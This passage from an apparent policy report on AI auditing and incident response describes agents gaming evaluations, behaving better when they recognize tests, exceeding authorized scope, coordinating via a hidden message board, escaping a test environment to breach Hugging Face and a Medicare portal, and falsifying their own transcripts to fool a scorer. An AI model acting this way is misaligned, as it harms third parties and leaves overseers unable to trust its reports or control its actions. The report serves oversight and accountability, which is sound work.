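The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a more relevant figure from Anthropic's system card. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made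 the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests one way to measure how much a model's behavior changes when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes putting Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and tested only one such change to the prompt.

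If models do cheat less when they recognize a test, this could badly distort safety test results. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of runs when it thinks the work is real and in 7% when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten, evaluators will measure a cheating rate of about 10%, less than a third of the rate customers will see.

Evaluators can run the same tasks with and without a line saying it is a test. If the results differ a lot, they should not treat good behavior as a reason to stop testing. They can move on to more realistic tasks, examine the model's internals or study how it behaves when the company's own staff use it. Reading the model's written reasoning will help less than it used to. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes.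 For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

Bad behavior is still strong evidence, even if the model suspects a test. During an AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behavior on the grounds that the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

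### Decide on release: the case of GPT-6.1 Astra

Once the tests are finished, someone with the authority to cancel the launch has to decide whether to release the model. The Forum reports that some developers separate the testers from the people who make this decision, so that the testers are under less pressure from the launch schedule.

OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October and had called it "state-of-the-art" in areas including software engineering and cybersecurity. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did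 worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and one on reporting the actions it had taken.

These tests measured the model's behavior rather than its capability. A developer that ran only capability tests after a jump in capability could have confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra was excellent at software engineering and released it. The first automated screen should therefore include behavior tests, and a clear decline from the previous model should be enough to escalate.

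Outsiders could verify that OpenAI had canceled the release. The Wall Street Journal reported it before the company confirmed it, and anyone could check whether the model went on sale in October. The reasons were much harder to verify. The public couldn't query an unreleased model, so they couldn't rerun the two evaluations or judge how far it fell short. They also couldn't rule out that cost or competition contributed to the decision. Jain's explanation is believable, since a company has little to gain from falsely reporting deception in its newest model, but it came from the company that ran the tests.

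OpenAI could let outside evaluators run the two tests on both GPT-6.1 Astra and its predecessor. This would check the company's account and help the evaluators improve their own methods. If the evaluators' own tests gave similar results for both models, they would know those tests were too weak to catch this kind of problem.

Canceling a release doesn't stop a company's own staff from using the model. Jain said OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company as well as for customers. A decision not to release a model should therefore specify who may still use it, for what purposes and under what monitoring.

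### Decide whether to order a wider audit

If the tests show that a model would be acceptably safe even without safeguards, a wider audit can usually wait for its scheduled date. An audit is more urgent if the model has a dangerous ability that the developer plans to control with filters, monitoring or better security. Tests of the model alone can't show whether staff watch the monitors or whether an intruder could copy the weights.

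An audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes at least a few weeks, so there may not be time for one between the last test and the planned launch. The developer can delay the launch or begin with a limited release, for example to trusted partners with low usage limits. A limited release works best against harms that grow gradually, because the developer can withdraw the model when problems appear. It offers much less protection against a single sudden disaster.

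A cheaper option is to have outsiders review the developer's written argument that the model is safe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. The reviewers disclosed this and stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that their conclusions hadn't changed during its publication review. Reviewers who see only the developer's report can find weak reasoning in it, but not a bad test result that the developer left out. An audit with access to the original test records is better suited to that concern.

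## What to do when a system changes after it has been assessed

Developers keep changing their models after release, so an assessment can go out of date within days. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) recounts that OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to short-term user approval, and reversed it within four days. The model kept the name GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

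### How an assessment goes out of date

Further training can improve a model's average score while weakening its safety training, so a better benchmark result isn't enough to justify an update. A system can also become riskier without any change to its weights.

New tools are a common reason for a system's risk to change after it has been assessed. A model that can explain how to break into a server is more dangerous once it can run the commands itself. Goemans and colleagues think most products built on leading models use standard tools and prompts that don't affect safety, but that a few products are exceptions. They cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in 2025. Giving a model more compute at run time can have a similar effect, as AISI's experiments with larger token budgets showed.

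A developer might also relax a filter because it blocks too many chemistry students, and so let through some of the requests it exists to stop. New users can bring new risks, especially if they have resources the original testers lacked. For example, a government agency might give a model classified data on software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would.

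Wider use of a model inside the company is easy to overlook because there is no launch. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The argument covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A conclusion about a model that helps 50 researchers may not hold once engineers use the model to change Android or Search. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and the developer then extended the monitoring.

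### State what the conclusion depends on

Ristea and Mavroudis split a safety claim into two parts: that a particular system passed a test, and that people now use that same system. They call a claim "bound" if a later reader can reliably work out from the system's name which configuration the claim is about. This has to hold for the whole period and all the users that the claim covers. An unbound claim may be true of the system evaluators tested, but readers can't reliably tell whether it applies to the one now in use.

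Auditors can make a claim easier to check by stating its validity conditions, the conditions on which it depends. Brundage and colleagues suggest that these include the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. The EU code similarly requires developers that sign it to give the AI Office a Model Report before release, in which they explain why the model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

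The table gives an invented list for a chat model.

| Condition | Automatic check | Conclusion that lapses if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are those that the evaluators tested | Compare the file's hash, a short code that changes if the file does | All results from testing the model |
| The only tool is web search | Compare the live permissions every hour | The model can't carry out a cyberattack by itself |
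| Each task uses at most 2 million tokens | Read the limit and actual use | Dangerous capabilities are below the threshold |
| The filter and its settings are unchanged | Compare the settings and send forbidden test requests daily | The safeguards stop most misuse |
| Customers are verified businesses | Check new accounts | The risk of misuse by customers is low |
| Only 50 safety researchers use the internal version | Read the access logs | Internal use is acceptably safe |

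When a condition of an assessment no longer holds, only the conclusions that depend on it should be withdrawn. If the developer adds a tool to the system, the result of the hacking test is no longer valid, but an auditor's finding about how the board handles warnings can stand.

Some conditions concern a model's behavior, which software can't check by reading a settings file. Google DeepMind's argument relied on Gemini lacking either enough stealth or enough situational awareness (a model's understanding of itself and its circumstances). The outside reviewers pointed out that developers work to improve some of the underlying abilities because those abilities make products more useful. Ordinary product development could therefore invalidate the argument. The reviewers wanted Google DeepMind to specify what observed behavior would invalidate the argument and how long it would otherwise remain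 valid.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking each safety claim to live measurements and updating the argument after every round of testing. It also warns that companies often build products on models that somebody else maintains and may update without notice. Such a company could ask for advance notice in its contract, and run its own daily tests in case the notice doesn't come.

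### Live certification

Under live certification, an audit conclusion has a status that can change after publication. Brundage and colleagues want the certificate to be flagged or downgraded when the system changes materially, until someone reviews it. A fixed expiry date is cheaper, but the system may change long before that date.

Other industries already have rules for changes after certification or approval. Organizations with information security certificates must keep their controls working and fix weaknesses as conditions change. An aviation company must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. AI is harder to certify this way because developers update it far more often, and the effects can be subtle or gradual.

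When a condition fails, software could mark the affected conclusions "under review", and the auditor would then have two business days to restore them, restrict the system or order more tests. Meanwhile, the developer could return to the assessed version. Customers should also be able to see the status, because otherwise they may keep relying on a conclusion that the auditor has withdrawn.

### Check that customers get the assessed model

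Automatic checks of this kind depend on the company reporting its real settings. Outsiders may want to confirm for themselves that customers are getting the model the evaluators tested, and a model's name isn't enough to confirm it.

Ristea and Mavroudis studied a code that OpenAI attached to responses to identify the configuration that produced them. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names, always sending the same prompt with the same settings. Even the steadiest, a dated version of GPT-4o that OpenAI presents as fixed, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of its responses. Different hardware or serving software could also change the code, so this doesn't show that the model's behavior changed 37 times. But an outsider can't use such a code to confirm that the system is still the same, and OpenAI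 now lists the code as deprecated.

Cryptographic attestation would give stronger evidence of whether a system has changed. The developer runs the model in a secure enclave, and the hardware signs each response with proof of the exact weights and software that produced it. This requires the developer's cooperation and expensive infrastructure, and it gives no protection if the developer controls the whole attestation system. Harmless changes also alter the proof, so someone still has to decide which changes matter.

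Behavioral fingerprinting lets an outsider check for changes without the developer's cooperation. The outsider sends a set of prompts, records the pattern of responses, and sends the prompts again later to look for differences. One method that Ristea and Mavroudis cite could tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight prompts, but detecting a small change within one version is much harder.

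If the weights are public, an auditor can run a reference copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes sending each prompt once to the provider and many times to the copy, then ranking the provider's response among the copy's. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. The test can detect a compressed version of the model, which a provider might use to save money.

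A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If it did this for 5% of requests, a check of 50 prompts would have a 92% chance of including at least one substituted response, but the auditor would still have to recognize it. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses the fact that substitution adds individual responses the claimed model would be very unlikely to write, while honest adjustments, such as making responses more random, mostly shift the whole batch. In tests on real and constructed data, the method detected low rates of substitution with few prompts while controlling false alarms.

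A dishonest provider might recognize the test prompts and treat them differently. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore suggest publishing some prompts, so that anyone can repeat the check, and keeping others secret. If only the secret prompts show a change, the provider may have adapted to the test. Even a perfect match wouldn't show who is using the model or how its developer's staff use it, so auditors also need internal records.

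### The EU rules on updates

Under Measure 7.6 of the EU code, developers must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" their case for accepting the model's risks. Samwald and colleagues give five examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, or soon will.
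- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

An assessment can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing. For example, if researchers publish a prompting method that doubles scores on a hacking test, the old score no longer shows what an attacker could achieve.

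When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new report, it must finish that report and a full risk assessment before customers get the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". The developer must send the new report to the AI Office within five business days of its approval, although the office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report.

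The deadline before release doesn't cover a change that only the company's staff use, even though internal agents may have access to very sensitive systems. But the code separately bars developers from using a model unless they have judged its risks acceptable.

Developers can reuse earlier work that is still valid. They can also do less if the new version is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, under the three conditions described earlier for outside evaluation. The reference model must either have passed a full assessment, with its report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to doubt its safety.

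The comparison is separate for each risk, so an update might qualify on biological weapons but not on hacking. Where the update qualifies, the developer can skip the outside evaluation and doesn't have to give independent researchers free access after release, but it must still assess the risk itself.

If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time to keep selling a model whose safety case depends on a comparison that is no longer valid. If an incident caused the loss of status, however, the developer would probably have to update the newer model's report sooner.

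### An example: giving a chat model control of a computer

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a chat model that can search the web, and now wants the model to control a customer's computer by reading the screen, clicking, typing and opening programs.

This change is clearly material. The code names access to additional tools as one reason to update the report, and lists computer use as a possible source of systemic risk. The developer probably can't use the lighter process to assess hacking risk, because the model can now cause harm in ways it couldn't before. The developer should finish a new assessment before launch, but can keep much of the old one.

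| Earlier check | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written biology questions | Keep if the weights are the same; otherwise rerun | Controlling a computer doesn't add to what the model knows |
| Practical biology tasks | Rerun | The model may now be able to operate specialist design software |
| Hacking tests | Rerun with the computer | The model can carry out steps that it could previously only describe |
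| Refusal tests | Rerun on computer tasks | A model that refuses a request in chat may still complete it as a series of innocent-looking steps |
| Filters | Rerun, adding web pages with hidden instructions | A filter built for chat may miss text in a screenshot |
| Staying within instructions and reporting actions honestly | Rerun | The model's mistakes can now delete files or spend money |
| Monitoring | Test again from the beginning | The old monitors read conversations and may not understand actions |
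| Security of the weights | Keep if the model can't reach the company's network | The storage hasn't changed |
| Audit of the release procedure | Keep, but confirm that staff followed it this time | The managers and rules are the same |

The developer has probably changed the model's weights by training it further to use a computer. If so, it should rerun the cheap text tests too, because a $500 question test costs less than a meeting about whether the old result still counts. Before repeating expensive work, such as a trial with novices in a laboratory, it makes sense to look for evidence that the result would be different.

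The new tests should match how customers will use the product. If customers can leave the model working overnight, a ten-minute test isn't enough.

Afterward, the developer should write new validity conditions, such as that the model asks before buying anything and works for no more than two hours at a time. If a product manager later raises the time limit to 12 hours, the software will report a failed condition.

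### How large a change is material?

Most changes are less clear-cut than this one. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, while the AI field has no consensus on what should require a new certificate. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other physical AI systems, suggests targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation only for changes to things like a robot's body, its physical authority or its "core behavior". This division is sensible, but people can still disagree about which behavior is core.

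US state laws leave similar room for judgment. California's SB 53 already requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a "substantially modified" frontier model, according to National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty, which the law firm Davis Polk says starts on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* indicates that developers' own safety frameworks must address when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure.

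Reviewing every change in depth would be impractical. A developer that updates its system weekly would need 52 reviews a year. At 20 business days each, those reviews would take 1,040 business days, or about four years of work. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months.

Slow reviews can also keep a dangerous version in use. If OpenAI had needed 20 business days of testing before any change, users would have had the overly agreeable GPT-4o for at least four weeks instead of four days. A return to an assessed version should need no new review if the tools and other settings still match. The EU test also helps avoid delays when a developer strengthens a filter, because that doesn't normally undermine the case for accepting a model's risks.

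But ignoring small changes is risky too. If each weekly update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one in a year is about 41%. Small changes can also add up without being caught by the EU test, much as they can with a compute trigger. The code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability when comparing a model with its reference, and it doesn't expressly rule out using a model that qualified for the lighter process as the next reference. The remedy is similar in both cases. Developers should compare every version with the last one that outsiders tested.

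A workable rule would start with automated tests of every change. Some changes would always require a deeper review, such as adding a tool that lets the model act on other systems, removing a safeguard or launching the system for children. The rest would be counted, and a full review would follow after 20 changes or once any important score had moved five points since the last full review. These numbers are arbitrary, so a developer should try them out on its past updates.

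Counting changes is crude, but it doesn't require knowing in advance what to measure. A test of dangerous capabilities, for example, would probably have missed that GPT-4o had become more agreeable. The developer should also log every change it considers immaterial, with the reason, and let an auditor check a random sample. If the developer had misjudged 10% of the logged changes, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mistake.

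## What to do after an incident or a near miss

Some faults pass every planned check and show up only when something goes wrong. The people in charge then have to stop the harm, warn others and find out what happened before the evidence disappears.

The table lists the steps in a sensible order, with the instrument that suits each one. The first three steps overlap and should begin within hours.

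| Step | Instrument | Question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contain | Continuous monitoring, by staff who can shut systems down | Has the activity stopped everywhere? |
| 2. Preserve the records and the model | The start of an incident investigation | Could an outsider reconstruct the event from what remains? |
| 3. Notify | A written notice to victims and authorities | Who could still come to harm because they don't know? |
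| 4. Establish the facts | Incident investigation | What happened, and in what order? |
| 5. Find the causes | Incident investigation with access to the model and its training records, plus an audit if managers ignored warnings | Why did it happen, and why did nobody stop it? |
| 6. Test the remedy | Automated evaluation, then red-teaming by outsiders | Would the fix prevent this event and others like it? |

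### Contain the problem without losing the evidence

Containment can take longer than expected. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to its technical report, OpenAI stopped the test soon after an alert on July 19 and shut down all known work with the main model's family by July 23. On July 29, it found another copy from the same family still running.

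Containment can also destroy evidence. Wiping a compromised server erases its logs, so responders should copy its storage first. They should also keep the exact model, with its settings and instructions, because a later version under the same name may behave differently. The EU code requires developers that sign it to keep their records of a serious incident for at least five years.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI encrypted the main model and locked it away from its own researchers. This contained the model well, but it also prevented investigators from running it. It would be better to keep a sealed copy that investigators can run on an isolated computer.

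Finding out what a model did is easier than finding out why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that one bad action isn't enough to conclude that a model knowingly worked against its developer. When researchers have looked closely at worrying behavior, they have mostly found benign explanations. A developer that chooses a remedy before finding out why the model acted as it did may therefore fix the wrong thing.

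### Why rerunning the usual tests isn't enough

Standard evaluations cover only the situations their designers thought of. Rerunning them and announcing that the scores haven't changed is the quickest response to an incident, but it can miss what went wrong. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved hundreds of agents that had found a way to communicate, so testing one agent at a time could not have reproduced it.

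The attack also began during a standard evaluation, a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. The agents had worked out how to generate the right answer to any task without solving it, so cheating could have produced a high score that looked like hacking skill.

Reruns can also miss rare behavior, and no number of them will reveal whose data an agent copied last month.

Evaluations are more useful at the end, for testing the remedy. OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but the incident involved models running without those protections.

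OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Replaying an incident against new safeguards is a good first check. But the company expanded this monitoring after learning what had happened, so outsiders should also try variations of the incident that its engineers haven't seen.

Showing a large improvement takes many runs. Suppose a model misbehaved in 1% of runs before a fix. After 300 runs without a problem, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. To show that it had fallen a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the developer would need about 30,000 clean runs.

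### How soon developers must report

The EU code sets one of four deadlines for a first report, depending on the type of harm. California and New York each set one main deadline.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
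| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Qualifying safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the EU code, the time allowed for reporting starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. A cyberattack has a shorter deadline than a death, perhaps because an attack may still be spreading while the developer writes its report.

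The first report can be incomplete. The developer must update it at least every four weeks and send a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved only once the developer has taken corrective measures, so a slow developer can delay the final report for a long time.

SB 53 is already in force. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of critical safety incident under it. Two count only if they cause death or injury: tampering with or theft of model weights, and loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer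 discovers the incident, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack.

The RAISE Act isn't in force yet. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Developers that don't report can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that lawmakers kept the 72-hour reporting rule but dropped third-party audits.

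OpenAI found a link between its agents and the Hugging Face breach on July 20. Counting from that day, a report would have been due on July 23 under New York's rule, July 25 under the EU code and August 4 under California's rule, if the event had qualified under each.

At a hearing on August 10, a California emergency official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the local news site Mission Local. Nobody had died, and the agents' attempts to falsify their records seem to have been aimed at an automated scorer, not at OpenAI's staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later and that none of them triggered the state's AI law. Arnold and Llerena argue that the incident shows a need for better rules on sharing information.

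A deadline that runs from discovery also gives more time to developers that are slow to discover incidents. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11, nine days before OpenAI realized it. Regulators should therefore ask for the date of the first internal alert as well as the date of discovery.

### The Medicare portal: three months without a warning

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent accessed both public and non-public data, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose the breach.

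The direct harm was apparently small. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But he complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, 2026).

The complaint is justified even if the agent copied nothing sensitive. Officials who don't know about a breach can't fix the vulnerability, check what else has left the system or look for other intruders using the same route. The government may have caused some of the later delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

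None of the three reporting rules would have fixed this, because they require reports to authorities in Europe, California or New York, not to a victim in Australia. A developer's own incident plan should therefore name the person who tells victims and set a deadline, such as 24 hours after identifying them. The first notice needs only the time of the event, the system affected, what the agent is known to have reached and a person to call.

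OpenAI informed Hugging Face much more quickly, on the day it made the connection. But Hugging Face had already discovered the attack and had announced it four days earlier.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. On May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents probing OpenAI's internal network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

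On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded a shared server. Responders investigated and found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7, but agents regained internet access the next day.

The repair closed one route, but the agents still had a reason to look for others. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and OpenAI blames the incident on the combination of these tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. An investigation in early July might have found all three. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't learn of the message board or understand its importance at the time.

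### Three visits to OpenAI

On July 29, METR agreed with OpenAI to investigate the agents' behavior. The results are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six days there. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits, about as much as an AAL-1 audit might cost.

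The investigation covered seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were their key actions, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the evaluation itself contribute to their behavior?

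OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the records the researchers read came from July 7 or later.

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions. The researchers asked for more and got another 200, along with the full contents of the main message board. These came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

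They then checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the agent that had written it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then supplied a much larger set for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. This time the researchers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to an agent in the set. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Anyone commissioning an investigation can ask for a similar check, which requires little trust in the company that supplied the records.

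The larger set also changed the findings. The researchers didn't learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, so a report written after two days would have left this out. They found falsification in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Their main goal was to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

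### Was the investigation independent?

Critics have good reason to object to the terms. Citing The New York Times, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data on only one week. Outside researchers later found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. Blumenthal asked whether METR had received any data about that site.

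The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. The researchers couldn't run the main model. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, except the broad scope and terms of the work. It also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than 100.

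Other critics argue that no other industry would call this independent. If OpenAI dislikes what METR writes, it can decline to invite METR after the next incident or stop providing credits. METR admits that a similar concern, not wanting to discourage developers from bringing in outsiders, influenced some of its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction.

The authors reply that they stand by their substantive conclusions. They think it is very valuable to bring in independent researchers early, and they praise OpenAI for answering their questions and sharing more data on request. They also say that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Without OpenAI's cooperation, the public would have had only the company's account and what Hugging Face could see from its side.

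Both sides have a point, because the researchers controlled their analysis but not the scope or the final text. Their report is good evidence about what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, especially since they tested their data and published its gaps. But the researchers weren't allowed to study whether the incident was isolated or whether managers responded well to the warnings, so the report is poor evidence on those questions.

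The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The researchers didn't see the company's report before publication and didn't check its claims. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but it chose those advisers itself. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's report also omits the exact prompt it gave the agents.

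### Using a suspect's relative to read the evidence

The researchers couldn't have read all the transcripts themselves, because many were millions of tokens long. If the average was 2 million, the whole set contained about 2 billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 45 years. They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

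These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the researchers sometimes didn't notice for a while. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying the behavior was.

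METR found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. A model that had cooperated with other agents against its instructions might do so again after reading a thousand examples. It might also share the other agents' blind spots, which could distort the findings without any intention to deceive.

A model from another developer would be less likely to share those blind spots. OpenAI might refuse to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but investigators could run a model with public weights on OpenAI's own computers. They could also plant known examples to measure how much the analysis misses. If they hid 50 falsified records in the data and the model found 40, they could estimate that it misses about a fifth of such cases. People should read the original records behind the most serious findings.

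Investigators also need practical help. GPT-5.6 Sol's safety filters initially interfered with the analysis of hacking records, so OpenAI switched them off. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the researchers could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An agreement made before an incident could provide for both changes.

### METR's proposal for finding root causes

Shortly before this investigation, METR had proposed a more thorough process. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

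Investigators would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards. They would ask whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the causes in training and judge whether the developer's fixes would address them.

The Hugging Face investigation covered the first part of this fairly well and almost none of the second.

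| What METR proposed | What its investigators could do at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | They could not run the main model |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident | They had most of the transcripts, after three visits |
| Interview staff | They spoke to nine researchers in some depth |
| Search training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
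| Retrain a model without parts of its training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Judge whether the planned fixes address the causes | Outside the agreed scope |

Investigators need access to training because training itself may have caused the behavior. OpenAI reports that the main model trained during a period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access, so training may have rewarded it for using them. Investigators could compare a copy saved before that period with one saved afterward, or retrain a smaller model without the affected runs. If the behavior was just as common without that training, they would have to look for another cause. OpenAI has studied its training runs, but nobody independent has checked its conclusions.

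Two obvious objections are that retraining a large model could be extremely expensive and that training data is among a developer's most valuable secrets. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to give the public basic facts. Investigators could also start by searching the training data on the developer's own servers, and pay for retraining only if they find a likely cause.

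### What air accident investigators can do

Air accident investigators already report in two stages. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for these investigations, calls for a preliminary report within 30 days that mostly gives facts, and a final report, within a year if possible, that explains the causes. METR published after four weeks, so its report is closer to a preliminary one. Its agreement with OpenAI didn't provide for a final report.

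In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. It is a government agency, so it doesn't depend on an airline to fund it or invite it back. It can demand records and testimony, and it decides what to investigate, so a manufacturer can't limit it to one week of data or prevent it from asking whether similar failures have happened before.

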